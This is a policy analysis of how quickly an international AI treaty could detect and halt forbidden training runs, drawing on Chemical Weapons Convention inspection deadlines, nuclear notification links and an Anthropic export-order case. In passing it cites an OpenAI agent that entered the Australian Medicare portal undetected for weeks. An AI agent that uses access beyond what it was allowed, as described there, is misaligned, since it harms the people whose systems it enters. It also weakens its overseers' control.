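The United States and the Soviet Union solved this problem for missiles. Under a 1987 agreement they set up nuclear risk reduction centers, which are offices in Washington and Moscow with a dedicated link between them and staff on duty at all hours. The staff pass on messages in agreed formats and do not have to judge them. A 1988 agreement required each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of a long-range ballistic missile, and notifications under later treaties went over the same link. Under New START, the last treaty limiting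 the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023. This is encouraging for the US–China channel, because it suggests that a line built for emergencies can later carry routine treaty messages.

The U.S. and Russian Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange notices of missile launches, are a limited precedent for reporting training runs. A government knows about its own missile launches, but it learns of a company's training run only when the company tells it. Duty officers can speed up every step after that report, but not the report itself. The centers also can pass on only what governments choose to send. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it stopped sending the treaty's notifications even though the link still worked. It said it would continue to announce missile launches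 under a 1988 agreement.

The remaining reform is to set fixed deadlines for governments to forward notices, which public health has tried. Under the International Health Regulations, each country keeps a national contact point that the World Health Organization (WHO) can reach at any time. A government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an outbreak may be an international emergency. It must also give a first answer within 24 hours when the WHO asks about reports from other sources. These rules make reporting through governments nearly as fast as a treaty can require. At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, the WHO's China office picked up the first public report from a Wuhan health commission website on December 31, 2019. The WHO asked the Chinese government about it on January 1, and the government answered on January 3.

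Although that reply was late under the rules, it was quick by the standards of this subject, and a two-day delay would do little harm even in Run B. The weakness came earlier, because the 24-hour notification period begins only after the government has made its own assessment. An AI agreement could avoid this by starting the national authority's deadline when the firm's message arrives. The authority could then forward the declaration first and check it afterwards.

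If the firm had one day to notify the national authority and had to copy an inspectorate staffed around the clock at the same time, notice of Run B would reach the inspectorate about 31 hours after training began, even if the duty to notify arose only when the run crossed the threshold. More than 13 days of the run would remain. The national authority therefore need not slow notification when a firm complies.

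### Why send notices through the state at all

Even if the inspectorate could receive declarations directly, the main reason to involve the national authority is that a government can legally force a company to answer. Treaties bind states, so an international body that asked a company for its training schedule could do little if the company ignored the request. The Chemical Weapons Convention relies on governments' legal power by requiring each member to make the treaty's prohibitions binding on people and firms in its territory, with criminal penalties.

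A single national contact also makes the state responsible for giving notice. If notice fails to arrive, other members can hold the state to account without first working out whether a developer, a cloud provider or the owner of the building should have sent it. This is partly why it matters who sits at each end of the US–China line. A message from a known office carries the government's authority, and the recipient doesn't have to wonder whether a company has misunderstood the form.

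Neither argument requires delaying the message. If the inspectorate receives a copy at the same time as the government, the government keeps all its power over the firm and remains answerable for the official version.

Secrecy is the harder objection. A full declaration under the MIRI draft includes the training code and access to the data, which a company would not want to send to a body with staff from rival countries. Governments also have secrets in the same clusters. The Liccardo–Kiley bill, an American proposal, seeks verification but would forbid participants in the technical talks to share proprietary intellectual property or sensitive national security information, IANS reports.

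One way around this is to split the declaration. The firm could immediately send the inspectorate a short notice with only the site, the start date, the number of chips and the planned total of FLOP, while the code and data arrangements go through the government more slowly. The short notice would still reveal roughly when the model will be finished. For a cluster that also does military work, a government might insist on seeing even those four facts before they leave the country. It could have 24 hours to do so, which for Run B would take up one day out of 15.

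## How long a chemical weapons challenge inspection takes

When a declaration is missing or looks false, the inspectorate needs to send inspectors into the building. Critics of routing inspections through national governments argue that getting them there takes too long. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a good test of this claim because it sets a deadline for nearly every step of a challenge inspection. A Director-General runs the convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, and an Executive Council of 41 member states supervises it.

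Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, establishes the right to request an inspection. Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the hour-by-hour timetable.

### From the request to the airport

A request can cover any place in the accused state, whether or not that state has declared it. The requesting state sends the request to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time, and the Director-General must acknowledge it within an hour. The requesting state must name the country, the airport, the size and type of the site, and the reason for suspicion, but it can withhold the exact location until shortly before the inspectors leave, which preserves some surprise.

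The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, but only if three-quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reported on a workshop where 28 experts from eight countries worked through a fictional inspection. The experts thought a block extremely unlikely, because it takes 31 of the 41 votes and a member who stays away in effect supports the inspection. The 12 hours don't make the inspection take longer, because the inspectorate keeps preparing while the Council deliberates.

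Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless the accused government gets 31 other governments to block it. An AI agreement would need to copy this default rather than the MIRI draft's consensus rule.

The Director-General must notify the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. There is no fixed limit on the time between the request and this notice, only an instruction to send the team as soon as possible. In Tucker's scenario, the request reaches The Hague at 7:45 on a Monday morning. The OPCW wants to send 30 inspectors, but it has no aircraft and most commercial seats are taken, so it flies in an advance team of four. It notifies the accused state at 4 a.m. on Tuesday, and the team lands at 5 p.m., about 33 hours after the request.

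### From the airport to the site

The main time limits run from the inspectors' arrival at the airport. The first step is to set the perimeter, the line around the area to be inspected. The host state has 24 hours to accept the perimeter the accuser requested or propose another, which must enclose the whole requested area. Even if the two sides disagree, the host must bring the inspectors to the site within 36 hours of their arrival. The two sides can then negotiate there for up to 72 more hours. If they still disagree, the host's perimeter stands.

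Those 36 and 72 hours add up to 108, which is also the deadline for letting the inspectors inside. Inspectors who lose the argument over the perimeter lose time but little access, since the host must give access within the requested perimeter either way.

Agreeing on a perimeter early may not get inspectors inside sooner. The rule requires access "as soon as possible", but the only firm deadline for an undeclared site is 108 hours, even when the host accepts the requested perimeter at once. In the workshop scenario, the two sides agree on a perimeter 28 hours after the advance team lands. The full team reaches the area at hour 33 and finishes its safety briefing at hour 36. The host then announces that nobody may enter until hour 108, so the inspectors spend the next three days watching the gates.

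While the inspectors wait, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets them work in a band up to 50 meters wide around the perimeter, where they can point instruments inward, take air and soil samples, and record traffic leaving the site.

### Adding up the worst case

Once inside, the inspectors have 84 consecutive hours and can stay longer only if the host agrees. The deadlines for an undeclared site add up as follows, assuming the minimum 12 hours' notice and a flight that arrives on time.

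| Step | Latest time after arrival | Latest time after notice |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors land | 0 | 12 hours |
| Host starts recording vehicles leaving | 12 hours | 1 day |
| Inspectors reach the perimeter | 36 hours | 2 days |
| Inspectors enter the site | 108 hours | 5 days |
| Inspection ends | 192 hours | 8.5 days |
| Host receives the draft final report | 20 days after the inspection | 28.5 days |
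| Executive Council receives the final report | 30 days after the inspection | 38.5 days |

The last row follows the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a bulletin in which the US Commerce Department explains the procedure to American companies. The totals in days are sums of the deadlines.

The workshop scenario is slightly slower when measured from the request, because the inspectors take most of a day to arrange the trip before they give notice. They get inside after 5.9 days and finish after 9.4.

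The final report takes up 30 of the 38.5 days, but governments can learn the main facts much sooner. The inspection team must submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its office, and the Director-General promptly passes it to the accuser, the accused and the Council. If the trip home takes a day, that report is ready about 12.5 days after notice. The later deadlines serve partly to protect secrets, since the host can review the draft final report and ask the OPCW to remove confidential material unrelated to chemical weapons.

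### Sites the inspectorate already knows

Access is much faster when a site is already in the state's declarations. Both sides have the site's boundary on file, so the host has no reason to spend days disputing it. The Bureau of Industry and Security calculates that a challenge inspection of a declared site starts at most 27 hours after the inspectors land if the host accepts the requested perimeter, or 39 hours if the two sides agree on an alternative at the airport. Both figures include up to three hours of briefing. Counting the 12 hours' notice, the inspectors get inside within about two days instead of five.

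An AI agreement could save the same three days by having states declare the boundaries of their large data centers in advance. Inspectors could then get to a forbidden training run at a known data center sooner, though this would not speed up access to a secret one.

Most chemical inspections are routine visits, which need no accusation. The notice depends on the class of chemical. Schedule 1 contains substances such as sarin that have almost no peaceful use, while Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals with progressively larger civilian markets. Singapore Customs' *Notification Period* gives the minimum notice and the length of the visit:

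| Facility | Notice | Length of visit |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 24 hours | As long as required |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours | Up to 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 120 hours | Up to 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | 120 hours | Up to 24 hours |

The most dangerous plants therefore get the shortest notice. A low-risk plant gets 120 hours, which is also the longest wait between notice and entry in a challenge inspection of an undeclared site. A routine inspector who gives 24 hours' notice can be inside a Schedule 1 plant well before a challenge team gets into an undeclared building, even though challenge inspections are often described as the fast, intrusive option.

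Singapore's national authority also visits the plant before the inspectors do, to help the operator prepare. This probably makes a chemical inspection smoother, but the same visit to a data center would give an operator with something to hide expert help in preparing for the inspection.

### What the national authority adds

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security hosts the inspectors at private sites and escorts them throughout. Under the Bureau's current regulations, *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*, the OPCW notifies the US national authority, which can pass the notice to the company whenever it considers appropriate. The company then has four hours to consent. If it refuses, the Bureau helps the Department of Justice seek a criminal warrant.

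The regulations set no time limit for obtaining the warrant, but the international deadlines leave room for this step. If the authority informs the company as soon as it hears from the OPCW, and the company refuses at the end of its four hours, the government would still have 116 hours to get a warrant before inspectors were due inside an undeclared site. It would have 35 hours if the site were declared and it had accepted the perimeter. A prepared government could probably get a warrant in either time, so going through the national government need not add a day to the total.

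The Bureau of Industry and Security warns in its bulletin that the terms of a court's warrant may still change how the inspection proceeds once inspectors are inside. The convention requires the host to allow the greatest possible access "taking into account any constitutional obligations" on property rights and searches, so a government that wanted to delay could cite its own courts.

The US government decides when to tell a company about an inspection. If it suspects the firm of hiding a training run, it can withhold the OPCW's notice until the inspectors have landed, which takes away most of the firm's time to prepare. A government on the firm's side could instead tell it immediately. The United States also offers companies a free advance team to help them prepare, if one is available. These rules exclude facilities belonging to the US government, where a state-run project would most likely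 be.

General treaty rules are meant to keep the other steps handled by national governments short. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification* require states to issue inspectors visas valid for at least two years and to designate enough airports that inspectors can reach any site from one of them within 12 hours. The MIRI draft's similar travel limit for chip clusters therefore has a precedent.

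### The same rules at a data center

The timetable would transfer to AI fairly easily, but the rules about what inspectors may do were written for physical evidence. Exit checks are the clearest example. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host must begin recording vehicles leaving the site no later than 12 hours after the inspectors land, which can be a full day after notice. The inspectors take over when they reach the site and may examine departing vehicles, but they may not inspect people leaving the site or their personal cars.

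The exit rules cover land, air and water vehicles but not data cables. Checking vehicles makes sense for chemical weapons, because a nerve agent production line is too large to carry out by hand. But a hard drive containing a model's weights fits in a coat pocket, and the operator could also send the weights of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 21 minutes.

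Managed access is a bigger problem because it allows the host to cover sensitive equipment, "such as computer or electronic systems", log off computers, and turn off devices that display data. Inspectors at a chemical plant who can't see the data can ask for a sample from the pipes instead, but inspectors at a data center are there to examine the computers themselves.

The host may not use managed access to conceal a violation, and wherever it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing forbidden is there. The treaty's examples include lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. An inspector at the doorway could see that a storeroom contains no shells, but racks of chips look much the same whether they are running a model for customers or training a forbidden one.

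Another managed-access technique suits data centers better. The host can ask inspectors to choose a certain number of rooms at random instead of seeing them all. In Tucker's scenario, this lets the host show five of a laboratory's 15 rooms and keep inspectors out of a high-security area down the hall. But a data center has many similar racks. If a fifth of them were running a forbidden job, inspectors who could see what 20 randomly chosen racks were computing would miss it about 1 percent of the time.

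That calculation assumes the job is still running when inspectors arrive, but an operator who knows they are coming can save a checkpoint and stop. Chemical evidence often lasts longer. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) describes a forensic team that found traces of sarin and mustard gas in a Kurdish village more than four years after Iraqi aircraft bombed it. But chlorine disperses quickly and leaves very little behind. An interrupted training run is more like chlorine, because it leaves mostly files and logs that the operator can erase or move.

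If a violator halts its training run on receiving notice and restarts when the inspectors leave, it loses up to 8.5 days. A challenge inspection could therefore delay a run even if the inspectors failed to find it. But the violator could also keep training and rely on managed access to hide the job. Under the convention, inspectors cannot operate a facility's equipment, and exit monitoring may not unreasonably hamper normal work there.

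Inspectors would probably learn more from records and staff than from the machines. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets them examine records they consider relevant and interview any employee with government representatives present. They could learn from electricity bills and job schedules about a run that had stopped the day before. The host can make this harder too. In the workshop scenario, every worker except the site manager stays home on official instructions, which the government says will give inspectors easier access. The government also has trouble finding the keys to several buildings.

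An AI treaty could close some of these gaps by requiring the host government to preserve job logs and network records from the moment it receives notice of an inspection. This rule could help expose a company that was hiding a run from its own government. But if the government were behind the run, inspectors would still depend on it to preserve evidence against itself.

### A procedure nobody has used

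As of July 2025, no member had requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The inspectorate trains for these inspections every year, and several countries have held trial runs, but no one has tested the deadlines above against a government that was trying to cause delays.

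By 2002, Tucker notes, the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba had accused the United States, but none of these disputes led to a request for a challenge inspection. In April 2018, after a chlorine attack on the Syrian town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. Greengarden argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead. Having chosen targets, they presumably knew enough to name a site for inspectors.

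The Washington workshop gives several reasons why governments hesitate to request a challenge inspection. A convincing request may require them to reveal intelligence, and anything they tell the Council is likely to leak. The accused country may retaliate with a request of its own. The convention sets no standard of evidence, so the decision to ask becomes political. Many countries would also regard a request made without private talks beforehand as an insult.

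An inspection that finds nothing can also leave the accuser worse off. Inspectors had visited one of the Syrian targets, the Barzah research center, in November 2017 and reported no activity inconsistent with the convention. Greengarden quotes a former US official who worried that another visit to Syria that found nothing would help Russia discredit the OPCW. In the workshop scenario, the accused country responds to an inconclusive report by demanding that Washington pay its expenses, lost profits and damages.

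There has been no challenge inspection in almost three decades, so the first request will look like a grave accusation, which gives governments another reason to avoid making it. The workshop participants thought one or two inspections a year would be healthy, because requesting one would then seem ordinary. The Arms Control Association (2021) has urged member states to set a precedent.

Although no challenge inspections have taken place, states have arranged special OPCW missions case by case in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. These arrangements had no 108-hour limit, and the missions often relied on the host's cooperation.

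It is hard to say whether AI would be different. The United States and China would have strong reasons to check on each other, but each would also have secrets in the data centers subject to inspection and could expect a request in return. A challenge inspection between them would raise most of the political problems that have deterred members of the Chemical Weapons Convention from requesting one.

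### Waiting in Syria and Iran

Syria gives the best evidence of what happens when OPCW inspectors need to reach a place quickly. Greengarden recounts that the attack on Douma was on April 7, 2018, and the OPCW sent a team on April 12. The team could not enter Douma until almost a week after it arrived, for reasons that included explosives, the general danger and a hostile crowd that confronted a reconnaissance visit. The final report came out on March 1, 2019, nearly eleven months after the attack.

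This was a fact-finding mission, so the deadlines for challenge inspections did not apply, and it took place in a war zone. A data center in peacetime should be easier to reach. Even so, the episode shows that inspectors can hardly dispute security as a reason for delay, whether or not it is the real one.

Syria also gave security as its reason for postponing an earlier visit to Barzah. The Executive Council had ordered inspections there twice a year, with unfettered access to all buildings. On January 19, 2017, the OPCW told Syria that inspectors would come on January 29. Two days before the team was due to leave, Syria asked for a postponement, and the inspection took place on February 25, more than five weeks after the notice. The inspectors still did not see every area. Greengarden points out that the delay would have allowed Syria to move chlorine cylinders out of the site, though there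 is no proof that it did.

Administrative gaps could also delay inspectors almost anywhere. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the convention's 193 members had not designated an airport for inspectors to use, although the treaty requires it. Twenty had given no usable answer about visas. Only 94 had given the OPCW a flight clearance number for chartered aircraft or explained how it could get one quickly. The OPCW warns that gaps like these could seriously affect its ability to respond promptly. Any of them could take up a day or two of a five-day schedule, even if the government acts in good faith and the site is easy to inspect.

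The nuclear deal that Iran reached with six powers in 2015 set a longer formal limit of 24 days from the request for access, compared with five days from notice under the chemical convention. If the IAEA asked to visit a suspicious undeclared site and Iran objected, the two had 14 days to agree on access or another way to resolve the concern. A commission of the deal's participants then had up to seven days to decide what Iran should do, and Iran had three days to comply.

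A decision by that commission required five of its eight votes. The United States, its three European partners and the European Union had exactly five, so together they could outvote Iran, Russia and China. As with the chemical convention, the negotiators had made sure that the accused country and a few supporters could not block an inspection.

Under a separate nuclear agreement, the IAEA asked Iran in January 2020 for access to two locations, but its inspectors did not get in until that August and September. A deadline of 24 days, or five, is useful mainly because a state that misses it has clearly broken a rule, but it does not guarantee access.

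### Before the request and after the visit

On paper, five days to get access is not long by arms control standards, but it would be a third of the 15-day run on a million chips. The criticism that challenge inspections are too slow is therefore only partly right about access. The longer delays can come before anyone requests an inspection, when hardly any deadlines apply.

The inspectorate cannot shorten that first period on its own. The OPCW's Director-General reminded the Executive Council in October 2025 that the organization "cannot initiate any investigation" and has to wait for a request from a state (OPCW, 2025). An AI inspectorate with the same limit could notice that a data center's declarations made no sense, but it would still need a government willing to accuse the host state.

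That government might instead start by asking the suspected state for an explanation, which the Chemical Weapons Convention encourages but does not require. If it asks through the Executive Council, the Council has up to a day to forward the question, the suspected state has up to ten days to answer, and the Council has up to another day to pass the answer on. If the government then requested an inspection, inspectors might enter an undeclared site 17 days after the question, plus the time needed to arrange the trip. The suspected state would have known it was under suspicion for most of that time.

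States do use this route. France joined in a request for clarification on March 5, 2026, and referred back to it in a further note on May 4, according to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). By then 60 days had passed, after which a state with an unresolved concern may ask for a special session of all member states. Requesting clarification is politically easier than requesting an inspection, but a short training run may end before the concern is resolved. The workshop experts advised going straight to a challenge inspection when the suspected violation is serious.

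After the visit, the Executive Council must review the final report as soon as it arrives and consider whether a violation has occurred, but it has no deadline for reaching a conclusion. If it wants stronger measures, it can refer the matter to a conference of all the members. A few extra weeks at this stage may be tolerable for a chemical stockpile, which will probably still exist.

Governments dealing with a training run would not need to wait that long. The Council must consider the case throughout the inspection, so its members could act on the preliminary report in the second week. An AI agreement could also let inspectors report a forbidden run to the Council from the site on the day they find it.

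## Whether a run is found and stopped in time

Suppose a foreign intelligence service begins to suspect on day 10 that a data center is running a forbidden job. Its government takes seven days to check the evidence, decide how much of it to reveal and write a request, and the inspectorate notifies the host the same day. The host then takes all the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows at an undeclared site. The initial 10 days and the government's seven days are assumptions, while the other intervals come from the treaty's deadlines.

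| Event | Day | Run A (73 days) | Run B (15 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion arises | 10 | 14% complete | 68% complete |
| Request and notice | 17 | 23% | Ended two days earlier |
| Inspectors enter | 22 | 30% | Over |
| Inspection ends | 25.5 | 35% | Over |
| Preliminary report | 29.5 | 40% | Over |
| Final report | 55.5 | 76% | Over |

For Run A, on 200,000 chips, the slow procedure works fairly well. Inspectors get in 51 days before the run ends, and if governments act on what the inspectors see, they can prevent about two-thirds of the work. If they wait for the final report, they can prevent a quarter of it. For Run B, on a million chips, the host receives its notice after the run has finished.

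Run A looks worse when judged by how much training has already happened. By day 22 it has used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If danger began at 10^26 FLOP, the run would have passed that point on day 15, before anyone had sent a request. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) counts detection as early only if it comes before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. Reaching Run A on day 22 is in time to stop it but may not be early by that definition.

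### Which delay matters most

The next table changes the assumptions and shows when inspectors would enter.

| Change from the first case | Inspectors enter | Run A at entry | Run B at entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 22 | 30% | Over |
| Site boundary already declared | Day 19 | 26% | Over |
| Request ready in one day | Day 16 | 22% | Over by a day |
| Suspicion on day 3 | Day 15 | 21% | Just over |
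| All three improvements | Day 6 | 8% | 41% |
| Accuser first seeks clarification | Day 34 | 47% | Over |
| Suspicion on day 44 | Day 56 | 77% | Over |

No single improvement is enough to catch Run B in time. Even with all three, inspectors arrive on day 6, when the run has already done about 2 × 10^26 FLOP and is three days past the illustrative danger line.

The time before suspicion arises matters most because it has no upper limit. In the first case, inspectors need twelve days from suspicion to entry, so they can reach Run A in time if suspicion arises by day 61, and Run B if it arises by about day 2. Assuming that suspicion arises by day 10 is probably generous for a cluster that already does lawful work. The last row uses 44 days because OpenAI took at least that long to learn that its own agent had entered the Australian Medicare portal. A training run is a different kind of event,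 but outsiders looking for one would also know much less than OpenAI did.

The methods Wasil and colleagues list for raising suspicion mostly detect buildings and chip shipments, which helps little when the cluster already exists. An insider could report a training run on its first day, although a determined violator might block employees from contacting the inspectorate. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular staff interviews as a partial answer, because employees with a scheduled interview don't have to find a safe way to make contact.

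Preparing the request is the longest step that an accusing government controls. Seven days is not much time to get an accusation against another state approved by lawyers, diplomats and the intelligence agency whose source it might expose. A government could shorten this step by agreeing, before it knows whom it would accuse, what evidence would justify a request.

The access step is the easiest for negotiators to shorten, and the draft by Scher and colleagues does so by requiring the host to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the Executive Council's call for a challenge inspection. During that time, officials from another member may inspect people and vehicles leaving. If the Council decided on the day of the request, inspectors would enter on day 18 in the first case instead of day 22. With a request ready in one day, they would enter on day 12 and find Run B about 82 percent complete.

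A 24-hour limit on access saves four days, but the MIRI draft gives the Council no deadline for its decision, and a week of argument there would use up the saving. The inspected country must also approve the team, although the inspectorate helps to keep lists of approved inspectors for this purpose. The draft has a milder procedure in which a state must acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Five days is half the time the chemical convention allows for an explanation, but still a third of Run B's length.

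The final report accounts for thirty of the 55.5 days, but governments do not have to wait for it before they act.

### Visits that need no suspicion

Random inspections remove the wait for suspicion. Suppose the inspectorate picks dates at random, with an average of *r* visits a day at each site, and announces each visit *d* days ahead. For a run of *L* days, the chance that at least one visit is both announced and begun during the run is

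*P = 1 − exp(−r(L − d)).*

A notice has to arrive at least *d* days before the run ends, which leaves a window of *L − d* days. On average, *r(L − d)* notices fall in that window, and if notices arrive independently and at random, the chance that none does is exp(−*r(L − d)*). The formula leaves out visits announced before the run begins, because a violator who knew that inspectors were coming would start later.

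| Visits a year at each site | Run A, 5 days' notice | Run B, 5 days' notice | Run A, 1 day's notice | Run B, 1 day's notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 5% | 33% | 7% |
| 12 | 89% | 27% | 91% | 36% |
| 52 | Over 99% | 75% | Over 99% | 86% |
| 88 | Over 99% | 90% | Over 99% | 96% |

A 90 percent chance takes about 12 visits a year for Run A and 88 for Run B (using its unrounded length of 14.6 days). Shorter notice makes little difference to Run A. For Run B, cutting the notice to one day reduces the visits needed from 88 to 62, which helps but is still more than one a week.

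Visiting each of 50 large sites 88 times a year would mean 4,400 inspections. If each inspection lasted as long as a challenge inspection, the inspectorate would need about 42 teams on site at any moment. Every data center would have inspectors in it for most of the year, so it would be simpler to station them there permanently.

Even a successful random visit tends to come late. At two visits a year, inspectors who catch Run A arrive on average a little after its midpoint. They have only a 5 percent chance of entering before Run A passes 10^26 FLOP. This equals their chance of catching Run B at all, because Run A takes 15 days to pass 10^26 FLOP and Run B lasts 15 days in total. Run B passes 10^26 FLOP on day 3, so a visit with five days' notice cannot come in time.

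If the same staff made regular visits instead, announcing one every 68 days (between five and six a year), at least one visit would fall inside every possible Run A. But the violator would know the dates and could plan around them, for instance by scheduling the whole cluster's lawful work for inspection week.

All these probabilities make the large assumption that inspectors recognize a forbidden run whenever they visit the site during it. Wasil and colleagues think that data center inspections will probably need chips with activity logs to detect unauthorized training. If inspectors recognize a run on only half of their visits, independently each time, the effective rate of visits is halved. Two visits a year then give a 17 percent chance of detecting Run A and a 3 percent chance of detecting Run B. Reaching a 90 percent chance takes about 25 visits a year for Run A and 175 for Run B.

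If the violator paused the run at every notice and the site kept no trustworthy records, extra visits would find nothing, but the pauses would delay the run. If each pause lasts 8.5 days, as it could in a challenge inspection, then at 12 visits a year the violator can train about three-quarters of the time, and Run A takes about 97 days instead of 73. At 88 visits a year it can train only about an eighth of the time, and Run B takes nearly four months. The delay would allow more time for evidence to emerge from other sources.

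### What a late discovery is worth

Finding out about Run B on day 22 does not prevent the model from existing, but it may still serve several other purposes, most importantly deterrence. A government deciding whether to cheat cares whether it will be caught and punished, and punishment may hurt just as much a month after the run as during it.

In the simplest model, a violator gains *G* from the run whether or not the violation is detected, and suffers a penalty *C* if it is. The violator is deterred when the chance of detection times *C* is greater than *G*. If the only risk were two random visits a year, the penalty would have to be about three times the gain to deter Run A and about 19 times the gain to deter Run B. The possibility of late detection lowers the penalty needed, because evidence keeps accumulating after the run. Employees leave and talk, auditors look at electricity bills,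 and a company that suddenly has a much better model has to explain where it came from. If this raised the eventual chance of discovery to 80 percent, a penalty only a quarter larger than the gain would be enough.

The argument that late detection deters states depends on the penalty staying the same after the run, which is doubtful in the most dangerous cases. A state that believes the finished model will give it a decisive military or economic advantage may expect to be too strong to punish. Late detection is therefore a more convincing deterrent for a model somewhat better than its rivals than for the superintelligence that the MIRI draft is meant to prevent.

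A late discovery can also lead to a ban on releasing the model to users. This removes most of the profit for a commercial firm. It does less against a government that wanted the model for its own laboratories or intelligence services, since they don't need a public release.

The period just after training may become more useful to inspectors if governments adopt a proposal by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He wants the law to make developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own models. The wait is meant to give human researchers time to study a new model, but it would also help inspectors. If a 60-day wait followed Run B, it would last until about day 75, nearly three weeks after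 the final report. A developer hiding the run would presumably ignore the wait, so the rule helps when a run is known and the dispute is about whether it stayed within its permitted size.

Governments could also demand that the violator delete the weights. Inspectors can watch someone erase a particular drive, but they cannot establish that no other copy exists. Copying a file leaves the original intact, so inspectors cannot detect it the way nuclear inspectors can detect the removal of plutonium, by measuring how much is missing from a store.

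A surviving copy would not need much hardware to run. The weights of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, at one byte per parameter, would fill the memory of about twenty H100s, which is close to the sixteen-chip limit above which the MIRI draft requires declaration. Compressed to half that size, they would need about ten H100s plus some working memory, and a group that small could legally sit outside any monitored facility. Once the run ends, inspectors may therefore be looking for a couple of server cabinets rather than one of the largest computing jobs in the world. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) observes that the American data centers that could run a system are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have trained it.

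Taking a violator's chips may be more useful than ordering it to delete the model, because it could keep a hidden copy. The Executive Council in the MIRI draft can require a violator to give up AI hardware. That would not remove the copy, but it would make further training and large-scale use harder, and inspectors can count chips.

### Who can order a halt

In his 1961 Foreign Affairs article "After Detection—What?", the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that the risk of discovery deters a violator only if it expects the harm from the response to outweigh the gain from the violation. The injured governments therefore need to be able and willing to react. Iklé doubted that democracies in particular would always be willing, since the evidence would be open to dispute and a strong reaction would be expensive. He was writing about nuclear arms control, where a violator usually needed time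 to turn a violation into usable weapons. A short training run can finish while a government spends two weeks arguing about whether to react.

The international bodies modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention have little power to stop anything themselves. The convention's Executive Council can ask a state to correct a violation by a certain date. According to Scher and colleagues' summary of the enforcement article, the treaty also provides for recommending remedies, including sanctions, and for taking the case to the United Nations General Assembly and Security Council. It gives nobody authority to shut down a plant. If the violator were the United States or China, it could veto any binding measure in the Security Council. For Run A, a prompt request to the host might come early enough to matter if the host was willing to comply, but an unwilling host could keep negotiating for the remaining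 seven weeks.

The MIRI draft goes considerably further. For a declared run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the draft's technical body can order a pause when monitoring shows worrying capabilities. It can also require a cluster's owner to power off its AI hardware whenever the available checks cannot show that the chips are doing permitted work, and the hardware would stay off until the owner could account for it. Ordering a shutdown could be faster than a challenge inspection because nobody has to prove that a forbidden run exists.

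Both powers still need someone on site to obey, and each member of the Executive Council can veto the technical body's decisions. The draft also allows chip features that let the Council disable hardware remotely. If these features worked, the Council would not need anyone on site to obey. Scher and colleagues believe current technology probably has weaknesses that chip owners could exploit.

If a state refuses to stop, the draft permits any single member to take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military attacks on data centers. The member must have credible evidence and publish its reasons, but it does not need the Council's approval first. The Council reviews the action afterward. Force is meant to be a last resort, after steps such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations".

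That exception would probably cover every short run, because sanctions take far longer than 15 days to work. Scher and colleagues hope that the deadlines elsewhere in the draft are short enough for members to wait for a ruling before using force. This is plausible for Run A. For Run B, a member that suspected a violation on day 10 would have to choose between waiting for a ruling that might come too late and acting on evidence that no inspector had checked. Bombing the data center would also not recover a checkpoint that had already left it.

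### A government acting alone

National governments have the most direct power over firms, and in June 2026 the United States used it on two finished models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. The order required the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for every customer to make sure it complied.

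A US official supported the company's account of the order by confirming that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). By the next afternoon in Washington, the outlet was reporting that Anthropic had cut off all customers. Dasgupta (2026) explains in *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive* that the order's legal basis was the Export Administration Regulations, which restrict exports of sensitive technology.

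A government and a cooperative company therefore needed about a day to withdraw two of the world's most advanced models. At that speed, a halt ordered on day 10 would stop Run B with more than three days left. The government also acted without a finding from any inspectorate. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow method for bypassing one model's safeguards, and that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

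The case is limited evidence about training because the order restricted who could use finished models and did not tell Anthropic to stop a run. An export rule restricts foreign nationals' access, so a training run on American soil with only American staff might have been able to continue. Anthropic also obeyed at once despite disagreeing with the order, which a firm hiding a forbidden run may not do.

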